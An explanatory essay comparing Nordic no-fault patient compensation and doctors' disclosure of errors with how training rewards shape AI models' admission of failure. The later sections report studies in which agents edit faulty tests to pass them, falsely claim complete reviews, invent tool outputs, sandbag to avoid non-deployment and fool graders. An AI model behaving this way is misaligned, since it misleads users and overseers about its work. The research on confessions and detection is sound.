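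Under Danish law, only what the team could have known at the time counts, so the injury was unavoidable. But the law also covers some unavoidable injuries, if they are rarer and more severe than a patient should reasonably have to endure. A week on a ventilator because of an uncommon allergy qualifies. The Finnish standard is what an experienced surgeon would have done, and such a surgeon would presumably have used the same gloves. The patient might then have to claim for an "unreasonable injury", a ground on which the Finnish centre rarely pays.

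If the patient had been wearing a wristband that recorded the allergy and nobody had read it, she would have a good claim in both the United States and the Nordic countries. The negligence and avoidability tests give the same result for obvious errors but differ for injuries that occurred even though the staff met the ordinary standard. American studies suggest that about twice as many medical injuries qualify under an avoidability standard as under negligence.

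As in New Zealand, a surgeon can help a patient claim compensation by saying only that treatment caused her injury, so the patient may be paid without learning that someone overlooked her wristband.

### Judging the care

Deciding whether an injury was avoidable means judging the care, even though people often call the Nordic schemes "no-fault". *Compensation claims after knee cartilage surgery is rare*, which compares Norway, Sweden and Denmark, goes further, stating that treatment must have been erroneous or substandard by current guidelines for a patient to be compensated. That description cannot be right for every claim, because the latex patient would lose under it, but it may describe how some assessors think. *The Swedish system for compensation of patient injuries* (Johansson, 2010) reports that in several disputed cases the company handling Swedish claims had not applied hindsight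 as the law required, and that hindsight has been particularly hard to apply to birth injuries.

A doctor may well take a finding that an injury was avoidable as criticism, even if nobody uses the word negligence. Melanie Rowles of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, argues in a presentation that no-fault schemes merely redefine legal disputes (Rowles, in *No Fault Compensation*). Her organisation has an interest in how governments design these schemes, but most claims fail, so there is plenty to dispute. Mello and colleagues report that about 45% of claims succeeded in Sweden and 34% in Denmark. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* reports that 32% of the 4,352 people who claimed in Norway in 2010 received money.

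A Swedish patient who loses a claim can ask for a review by the Patient Claims Panel. A current or former judge chairs it, and three of its six other members represent patients. In 2004 it considered over 1,000 cases and recommended a change in the patient's favour in 11% of them. Patients in Sweden and Denmark can also appeal to a district court. Only about one claimant in ten appeals, and few win, so the courts decide only a small part of what patients receive.

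### Compensation and discipline

The designers of the Swedish scheme left out discipline and deterrence because they thought these could interfere with compensating patients. According to *What can we learn from patient claims?*, Löf does not share information about claims with regulators or professional disciplinary bodies. Denmark has a separate board for patients' complaints and doesn't routinely pass information between the complaints and compensation systems. In Norway and Finland, too, one body decides on compensation while supervisory authorities deal with clinicians' conduct and licences.

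This separation protects clinicians from the consequences of a claim but not from a complaint, and a Danish patient who learns of an error can file both. Mello and colleagues point out that with two separate systems, clinicians can feel besieged by several investigations of the same event.

Sweden later softened its disciplinary system too. Until 2011, its Medical Responsibility Board could admonish or warn a clinician for incorrect treatment. The Patient Safety Act, which took effect that year, abolished these two milder penalties. The board can still impose probation or revoke a licence, and the supervisory authority can still criticise a clinician's care.

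### Denmark's protected reports

Denmark's Act on Patient Safety has required health professionals to report adverse events since January 2004 so that the health service can learn from them, according to Harter's student thesis on the reporting system, *The Supportive and Impeding Nature of*. The system is confidential, and the act bars employers, supervisory authorities and courts from punishing a clinician for having made a report.

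The act protects the report, but the authorities can still use other evidence to investigate the event, for example if a nurse reports an overdose and the patient complains about it. Filing a report also does not inform the patient about the event.

Before the act, the Danish health ministry helped pay for a survey of what would make hospital staff willing to report. In *Spørgeskemaundersøgelse af lægers og sygeplejerskers holdninger til rapportering af utilsigtede hændelser*, Madsen, Andersen and colleagues (2006) present the 2002 answers of 703 doctors and 1,305 nurses in four counties. The response rate was 46% for doctors and 53% for nurses. Only 18% of the doctors preferred an anonymous system. Most wanted the recipient of a report to know their name but keep it confidential, at least unless they had broken the law.

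The doctors' reasons for holding back suggest that a ban on sanctions could solve only part of the problem. About 31% agreed that the risk of a reprimand might stop them from reporting or mentioning an event. More cited the lack of a tradition of reporting (39%), the risk of press coverage (37%) or not wanting to look like a bad doctor (36%), while 26% said that reporting was too much trouble.

Many events still go unreported. *Work environment influences adverse events in an emergency department* asked 98 nurses and 26 doctors at a Danish hospital about adverse events in the previous month, and they recalled 742. The study supports earlier findings of severe underreporting. But the most common events were missing documents, referrals that nobody had carried out and unavailable blood tests. Staff may have left many of these unreported because they were busy and the consequences were not serious.

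### What Danish doctors would tell patients

Madsen and colleagues also asked doctors about disclosure in two hypothetical cases. In the first, the doctor forgets to order a blood thinner before an operation and the patient develops a clot in his leg. In the second, the doctor mixes chemotherapy wrongly and gives a 42-year-old woman ten times the intended dose, which could permanently damage her heart. The table shows the share of doctors who would "definitely" take each of the actions listed.

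| | Forgotten blood thinner | Tenfold overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient about the clot, or about the overdose and its risks | 92% | 81% |
| Explain that an error had led to the missed drug | 53% | Not asked |
| Say "I made the error" | 42% | 65% |
| Express regret | 68% | 85% |
| Explain how to complain | 55% | 75% |
| Explain how to claim compensation | Not asked | 78% |

Three-quarters of doctors said they would definitely explain to the overdose patient how to complain, even though a complaint could lead to a disciplinary case against them. However, they did not face that risk when answering a questionnaire.

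Danish doctors were also more willing to disclose harm than the error that caused it. Of those who considered the case of the forgotten blood thinner, 92% said they would definitely mention the clot, but only 53% would definitely explain the error and another 35% probably would. The Danish doctors seem more open than those in Gallagher's North American survey, but they rated each action separately, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

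The survey also contained a small experiment on blame. Half the staff read that the doctor or nurse forgot the blood thinner on a hectic shift with constant interruptions, and the other half read that the shift was quiet and their mind had wandered. Doctors' answers did not differ between the two versions on any question. If fear of personal blame kept doctors silent, those who read the quiet version should have been less open. Nurses who read the quiet version were less willing to record the omission or tell a manager, and more inclined to keep it to themselves, but nurses' answers about what to tell the patient did not differ significantly between versions.

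Doctors thought less well of their colleagues. When asked whether some colleagues occasionally withheld information about an event from the patient involved, 41% said yes, 19% said no and 40% did not know. About 325 doctors then rated possible reasons for withholding it. Around 70% agreed that colleagues wanted to avoid making the patient anxious, 62% that they held back because the patient might complain, and 57% that they found it embarrassing to talk about an error. These are guesses about other people, but worry about complaints seems to have remained even though patients in the country had been able to get compensation without a malpractice suit for ten years.

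Danish patients cared more about an admission of error than doctors realised. *Do doctors and nurses know what patients want after adverse events?*, by Andersen, Madsen and colleagues, compared answers from 182 outpatients and 291 doctors. Sixty per cent of the patients said it would be exceptionally important that the person who made an error admitted it, but only 28% of doctors expected patients to feel so strongly. Doctors also underestimated the wish for punishment, so a Danish doctor's fear of a patient's anger was not necessarily irrational. About 44% of patients thought it exceptionally or very important that the person at fault be rebuked or otherwise sanctioned, while 11% of doctors expected this.

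### A comparison with Britain

One of the Danish cases came from a British survey published in 1999, so it allows a rough comparison with a country where patients have to prove negligence. In this case, the capsule around a patient's lens tears during a cataract operation. The surgeon has to make a larger cut, add stitches and use a different artificial lens, which leaves about a one in ten risk to her sight. The next day she feels well and is happy with the operation.

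Ninety-five per cent of the Danish doctors thought the surgeon should tell the patient about the problem, compared with 60% of British eye surgeons. Eighty-nine per cent of the Danes and 33% of the British surgeons thought the surgeon should also mention the possible consequences. British patients were much closer to the Danish doctors, with 92% wanting to hear about the problem.

The difference is large and in the direction that the fear explanation predicts, and free hospital care is unlikely to explain it because Britain provides that too. But the British respondents were all eye surgeons, who may regard a torn capsule as routine and would have to tell the patient themselves. The Danes came from many specialties, so most were giving an opinion about somebody else's operation. They also answered three years later, soon after a Danish study had found that almost one hospital patient in ten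 suffered an adverse event. And a capsule can tear without anyone making an error. The comparison is a reason to study the question properly, but it is weak evidence that the compensation scheme made Danish doctors more open.

### How often injured patients claim

Swedish law requires staff to tell injured patients that they can claim compensation. Two studies of hip operations suggest that most patients with a good claim never make one.

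*Patient claims in prosthetic hip infections* (Kasina, Enocson and colleagues, 2018) used national registers to find 441 infections after hip replacements performed between 2005 and 2008. Only 112 of these patients (25%) had filed claims, and Löf accepted 108. *Only 8% of major preventable adverse events after hip arthroplasty are filed* (Magnéli, Unbeck and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the records of 1,998 patients who had hip operations between 2009 and 2011 and found major preventable adverse events in 744. It estimated that patients filed claims for about 8% of such events, with 13% after planned surgery and 0.3% after emergency surgery.

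The 8% is higher than the 1.5% in the Harvard study and the 2.9% in New Zealand, but it covers only major injuries after one kind of operation, and its uncertainty range is 1% to 15%. Swedish and Danish administrators estimated that about 10% of all injured patients claimed, which seems too high compared with these records.

Patients who don't claim may still have been told everything about their injury. An infected hip joint is hard to hide, since treatment involves weeks of antibiotics and often more surgery, so most of the patients who did not claim must have known about the infection. They may not have known that Swedish law normally treats it as an avoidable injury, and Kasina and colleagues suspect that staff often failed to tell them. They suggest that some staff may not know about the duty to inform patients, while others may think an injury too minor or wrongly believe that a claim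 would get a colleague into trouble. If the last explanation is right, some staff still fear a penalty that a claim no longer brings. Neither study recorded what patients were told.

The share of infected patients who filed a claim ranged from 0% to 50% across Swedish counties. Chance could explain much of this variation in counties with few infections. If some of it is real, local habits must matter, because the same law applies in every county.

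The two studies also allow a crude before-and-after comparison of the 2011 reform. Most claims in the earlier group were probably made before Sweden abolished disciplinary warnings, and many in the later group afterwards. Magnéli and colleagues found 150 joint infections, and patients had claimed for 37 of them, again 25%. The reform made no visible difference to claims for infections. It might still have affected disclosure, because a claim couldn't lead to a warning even before 2011 and patients usually know about an infection without being told.

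### Help from staff

Clinicians help patients with many of their claims. Mello and colleagues cite an estimate from 2000 that care providers assisted with 60% to 80% of Swedish claims. Danish physicians filed about 15% of claims themselves and helped with most of the others. American surgeons probably would not give this help to patients who were about to sue them.

However, these percentages count only patients who claimed. If 8 in every 100 patients with a major preventable injury file a claim, and staff help with 60% to 80% of those claims, about five or six of the 100 receive help. Nothing is known about what staff told the other 92. The staff member who helps may be a family doctor who had no part in the injury.

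### Welfare and trust

Generous welfare could keep claims low even if every doctor disclosed errors. A Swede with an infected hip already has nearly free treatment and sickness benefits, and the average payment in Magnéli's study was only €5,220, so an elderly patient might reasonably decide not to claim. Low claim rates are therefore poor evidence that doctors stay silent. A rise in claims is equally poor evidence that they have become more open. *Compensation claims in pediatric orthopedics in Norway between 2012 and 2018* reports that Norwegian claims grew from about 200 in 1988 to 5,676 in 2018, but a new scheme would attract more claims as people heard about it, whatever doctors told their patients.

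Trust also makes the comparison harder. Mello and colleagues describe the Nordic countries as less litigious than the United States and less inclined to challenge doctors. Doctors who expect fair treatment from patients and regulators may speak more freely, and might have done so even without patient insurance. Trusting patients may also ask fewer questions, which makes it easier for doctors to stay silent. In a population survey in Tromsø, Norway, about 40% of people who had experienced an adverse event considered complaining, but only about 10% complained in writing.

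Hågensen, Nilsen and colleagues (2018) interviewed 15 former patients in Norway about how hospitals disclosed and responded to adverse events. Some had little trust left, and the paper's title, *The struggle against perceived negligence*, reflects what the patients felt they had faced. Patient ombudsmen recruited the participants, so the group probably included few satisfied patients. Their accounts show that a compensation scheme does not guarantee a good response from the hospital, but they do not show how often the response is bad.

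No study appears to have measured disclosure before and after any of the four schemes began, or compared what Nordic patients are told with what patients are told where they must sue for compensation. A 2016 review for the British government proposed that removing personal liability and separating compensation from discipline help physicians to disclose injuries. According to Rowles's summary, the review also warned that health systems and individual circumstances make strong causal claims difficult. Swedish hospital records could supply some of the missing evidence. Magnéli and colleagues reviewed 5,422 admissions for signs of injury, and reviewers could search the same kind of notes for any record that someone had told the patient about the injury.

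## Penalties for admitted failure in the training of AI models

An AI model that fails at a task can report the failure or present it as a success, and the way developers score its answers in training affects which becomes more common. Developers can test this effect more directly than a country can test how penalties affect what doctors tell their patients about errors. They can train copies of one model under different scoring rules, whereas a country can't run its compensation system twice with a different penalty for admitting an error each time.

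In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader (a person, a program that runs tests, or another model) gives each attempt a score called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make text from high-scoring attempts more likely and text from low-scoring attempts less likely. This process works whether or not a model can feel fear or intend to deceive. "Admit" and "conceal" here describe only how a model's output compares with what it did.

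### When hiding a failure scores better

Suppose a model has failed at a task. An answer that admits the failure scores 0. An answer that presents it as a success scores 1 if the grader misses the failure and −k if the grader catches it, which happens with probability d. On average, concealment scores

(1 − d) − k × d

and this is more than 0 whenever

d < 1 / (1 + k)

If k = 1, the penalty for a hidden failure that is caught equals the reward for a success, and hiding a failure scores higher on average than admitting it unless the grader catches at least half of such answers. If k = 4, hiding scores higher only when the grader catches fewer than one in five. A grader that gives 0 to every failure, admitted or caught, has k = 0, and hiding then scores higher unless the grader catches every hidden failure.

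A clinician deciding whether to tell a patient about an error faces the same tradeoff, and treating admissions more leniently helps in model training too. If an admitted failure earns half a point instead of nothing and k = 1, the grader needs to catch only a quarter of concealed failures to make admission the better choice.

Graders may catch fewer false claims of success than developers assume. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that model graders tend to treat confident closing language as evidence that a task is complete. The paper also found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, so developers can't assume that the problem is confined to the hardest ones.

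### Admitting uncertainty

A model may also not know whether its answer is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make up plausible facts partly because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, even a random date has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

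Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula). A model that is right 75% of the time then averages 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as for "I don't know". If the penalty is k points, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" when the chance of being wrong is below 1/(1 + k), the same threshold as for concealing a failure.

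A perfect grader would remove the incentive to conceal failures, because a concealed failure earns points only when the grader makes a mistake. It would still reward guessing unless wrong answers lost points, because a guess can be right. Kalai and colleagues show which answer a scoring rule favours, but not how much training on that rule changes a particular model.

### Confessions scored only for honesty

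Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make it safer for a model to admit failure, rather than riskier to conceal it. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession, a report requested after the model's answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

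*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding a model's honest confessions to a tip line on which a wrongdoer can turn himself in and keep what he gained. If a model cheats and its answer scores 1, an honest confession earns a further reward and does not lower that score.

The confession grader can be fooled too, but Barak and colleagues think that honesty is usually the easier way to score well. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the answer grader, so training on the answer's score favours the trick. If a false confession would also fool its grader half the time, an honest one is still the better choice as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. This should be easy, because the model can point to where it cheated and the grader only has to check that claim.

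One experiment used a grader that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training, the model began adding "(12)" or "(18)" to sentences of other lengths, and the grader increasingly accepted them. The same grader scored the model's confessions about whether it had followed the instructions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure to follow the word counts. This is the best evidence for the method, because the answers became more misleading under one reward while the confessions became more accurate under the other. But the experiment had no comparison run without confession scoring, so it doesn't show how accurate the confessions would have been without it.

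Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, on tests unlike the training tasks. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that the behaviour had broken an instruction and less likely to say only that it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training, and an analysis of the untrained model's errors found no deliberate omissions. The training may therefore have made confessions more thorough rather than more honest.

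Results appeared to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In this test, the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model confessed to wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had given them to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. These confessions resemble the answers of physicians in Gallagher's survey who would tell a patient about the harm but not about the error.

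Confessions were also less reliable when the model was confused than when it had deliberately misbehaved, because a model can't confess a mistake it doesn't detect. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) attributes almost all missed confessions to confusion, and reports that on average the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases rather than of the violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

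An independent replication used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and only partly succeeded. The false word counts did not appear by themselves during training, so the experimenter had to ask the model to print a count after each sentence. The model's confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, while the share of answers with false counts fell only from 95% to 81%. The replication scored these confessions with a program that counted the words, so it did not test whether a weak grader is good enough.

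The replication also tested whether pressure in the instructions would make confessions less honest. Warning the model that failed answers would be rejected and counted against its score did not make them less honest, but explicitly ordering it to claim full compliance reduced honest confessions to about 3%. In models without confession training, requiring a word-by-word count before the confession removed most incorrect confessions. At this scale, most false confessions seem to have occurred because the models failed to check.

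### How often AI agents misreport failed work

An AI agent is a model that can take actions such as reading files and running commands. Its final report is often all that the user reads. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models large but feasible review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security flaws, and used the log of each run to see which files the agent had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

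| What the agent reported after leaving a file unread | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports, so these figures are probably too high for ordinary work.

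Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. In one session, an agent reported that it had repaired a database, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The agent may simply have been wrong, so the 37.24% may include mistakes that no change in the penalty for admitting failure would prevent.

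Other studies looked for signs that the agent had detected the failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that searched for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner. Its log contained "Dose found: None", but its answer gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly. One asked for a function that recognises palindromes while ignoring capitals and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". According to the instructions, the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. Three other models changed their code to pass the faulty test, or edited the test itself, in 65% to 86% of attempts. They clearly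 explained the conflict in only 27% of the reports that followed, although they had recognised it in their recorded reasoning in 95% of these cases.

Telling agents that a human auditor would review every change had no statistically significant effect on cheating in the three models that cheated, after correction for multiple tests, even though it should have made detection seem more likely. When Ozer and Nti instead told the agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave the faulty test failing, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, no agent cheated in 280 attempts. Those attempts included two more models that had cheated often without the instruction.

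*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports on how AI agents responded when a tool, such as a database search, failed to return a value. In 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the instructions, agents invented a value or a reason for withholding one. Adding one sentence that named a way to report failure cut this rate about tenfold. When the tool's output clearly showed that it had failed, agents reported the failure honestly.

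These results suggest that many agents can already admit failure when their instructions provide for it. They don't show how much a penalty for admitting failure matters, because the added sentences also told the agents what to do.

### Whether training discourages admission

Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may score an honest report of partial work below a false claim of completion, in which case training would penalise disclosure. They did not test this, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that an earlier model, o3, made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Three later OpenAI models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped, since the rate without it is unknown and an unfinished review is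 different from an impossible task.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models that already tended to admit failure. The task was a puzzle in which the model must write an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to reach a target. A program checked each answer exactly and rewarded only correct ones. Every failure scored the same, whether or not the model admitted it.

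Admission rates then varied widely. Feng and colleagues repeated the same training 20 times with one of the models. The trained copies solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten copies ended with a higher admission rate than the starting model and ten with a lower one.

Training can discourage admissions of failure even when an admitted failure scores the same as a confident one. The training software compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. If 3 of 8 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.375, and a failed attempt falls 0.375 below it. The software applies that deduction to the whole attempt, including a sentence such as "this solution is wrong". Confident endings get the same deduction in failed attempts, but they also receive credit in successful ones, where admissions of failure hardly ever appear.

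Feng and colleagues found that this credit counted against failure reports in all 517 groups of attempts where it applied. When they shielded the report from it in three pairs of training runs, admissions rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Three pairs are weak evidence because identical training can produce such different results. Follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs did not show that shielding made admission rates more consistent. Removing the deduction for failure altogether lowered task performance.

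### The comparison with medicine, part by part

A model's confession goes to the developer who requested it, not to the user, so in medical terms it is reporting rather than disclosure. OpenAI says that models confessed to behaviour they had hidden in their answers. A user who saw only the answer would be no better informed than a patient whose nurse had reported an error only to the hospital.

The protection for a confession also differs from an apology law, under which a patient who has heard the apology can still look for other proof. The grader that scores a model's answer has no access to the confession, so an admission can't lead it to the failure. This is closer to separating compensation from discipline, as New Zealand did in 2005. Denmark's protected reports are perhaps closer still, because the authorities there can investigate the event from other evidence, just as the grader can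 detect the failure without the confession. Confession training goes further than either system by rewarding the admission.

That separation lasts only if developers maintain it. The ML Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away the behaviour they reveal. Such training could produce a model that behaves well, or one that misbehaves and stops confessing. A confession used in this way would resemble a New Zealand compensation claim before 2005, which could lead to a report to the Medical Council.

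The separation is also incomplete inside the model. A model's weights are the numerical settings that determine its output, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same weights that produce the model's ordinary answers. Training the confession could therefore affect those answers too. The paper's method instead puts honest reporting in an additional set of weights, which stays switched off while the model does its main work.

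The penalties work very differently:

| | Clinician | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| How a penalty affects behaviour | Mostly through expectation, since sanctions are rare | Through scores applied to many attempts |
| What the penalty can take away | Money, time, reputation, the right to practise | Nothing the model owns; it changes later output |
| Chance that concealment fails | Unknown | Measurable, if developers plant known failures |
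| Other reasons for silence | Shame, concern for the patient, doubt about the cause | Undetected mistakes, unclear instructions |

Physicians can fear lawsuits throughout their careers without ever facing one, and in Kaldjian's 2007 survey, those who had been through litigation were no less inclined to disclose errors than those who hadn't. A law that makes admission safer may change nothing if doctors don't know about it or don't trust it. A developer who changes how an AI model is scored for admitting failure doesn't have to convince the model that admission is safe, because the new score takes effect through training. That effect can persist after deployment, when no one is scoring the answers.

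An exception to this contrast is that a penalty that exists only in the instructions can evidently affect some models. In about a third of the cheating attempts that Ozer and Nti examined, the model's reasoning addressed whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. In an unplanned extension of their experiment, the warning about an auditor reduced cheating by the model Kimi K3 from 57 of 60 attempts to 26. The evidence does not show that this response is fear, and Ozer and Nti explicitly avoid claiming that models feel stress or temptation.

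The argument that clinicians and AI models have comparable roles rests on their incentives. Both often know more about a failure than the people who judge them, and both may do better by hiding it when detection is unlikely. Both also give partial accounts. Some of the cheating agents mentioned a "compatibility value" in their code without saying that it broke the specification, much as a clinician might say "I am sorry about what happened" without disclosing the error. The formula doesn't depend on feelings, so it applies to anything whose behaviour responds to rewards.

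An AI model has no licence, income or insurer, which the usual explanation says clinicians fear losing. The medical surveys suggest that shame and the difficulty of the conversation also keep doctors silent, and a scoring rule contains nothing equivalent. A surgeon and a model may also avoid the word "error" for different reasons, the surgeon because a lawyer once advised it and the model because graders preferred smoother reports. The comparison is therefore useful for judging what a rule rewards, but it is poor evidence about why a person stays silent. Even if confession training worked perfectly, it would not show that doctors would talk freely once admission was safe.

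### Varying only the penalty for admission

No published experiment seems to have varied the penalty for admission while holding everything else constant. Feng and colleagues came nearest when they shielded failure reports. A fuller test could use the same kind of puzzle, which a program can check exactly. Every answer would end by stating whether the model had solved the problem. The program would audit a random 20% of the answers that claimed success, and the scoring would be:

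- 1 point for a correct answer, or for a false claim of success that escapes the audit
- −1 point for a false claim that the audit catches
- *a* points for an admitted failure

A false claim would then earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. Researchers would train copies of one model with *a* set at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and change nothing else. If training favors whichever behavior earns more points, concealment should increase in the first three groups and admission in the last two. If admission rates barely differed between groups, the penalty would matter less than the formula implies.

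The starting model would already have to admit some failures, because Feng and colleagues found that rewards can't reinforce an admission that never appears in the model's attempts. Each group would also need many training runs, because the admission rate in their main experiment had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points across identical runs. With one run per group, the typical chance difference between groups would be about 27 points. Averaging 20 runs per group would reduce it to about 6.

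Generous scores for admitting failure could teach a model to solve fewer problems, because when an admission earns 0.9, a solution earns only 0.1 more. The model may also report failures that did not happen. When *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about four kinds of behaviour that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, the model confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Researchers should therefore measure false confessions before training as well as after.

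A further experiment could separate the effect of expecting a penalty from the effect of receiving one. One group of models would read that admitting failure loses points, although the scoring would deduct nothing. Another group would lose points for admitting failure, without any warning. If the first group admitted fewer failures after reading the warning but before any training, that would be the closer parallel to a physician who has never been sued but stays silent because she expects to be.
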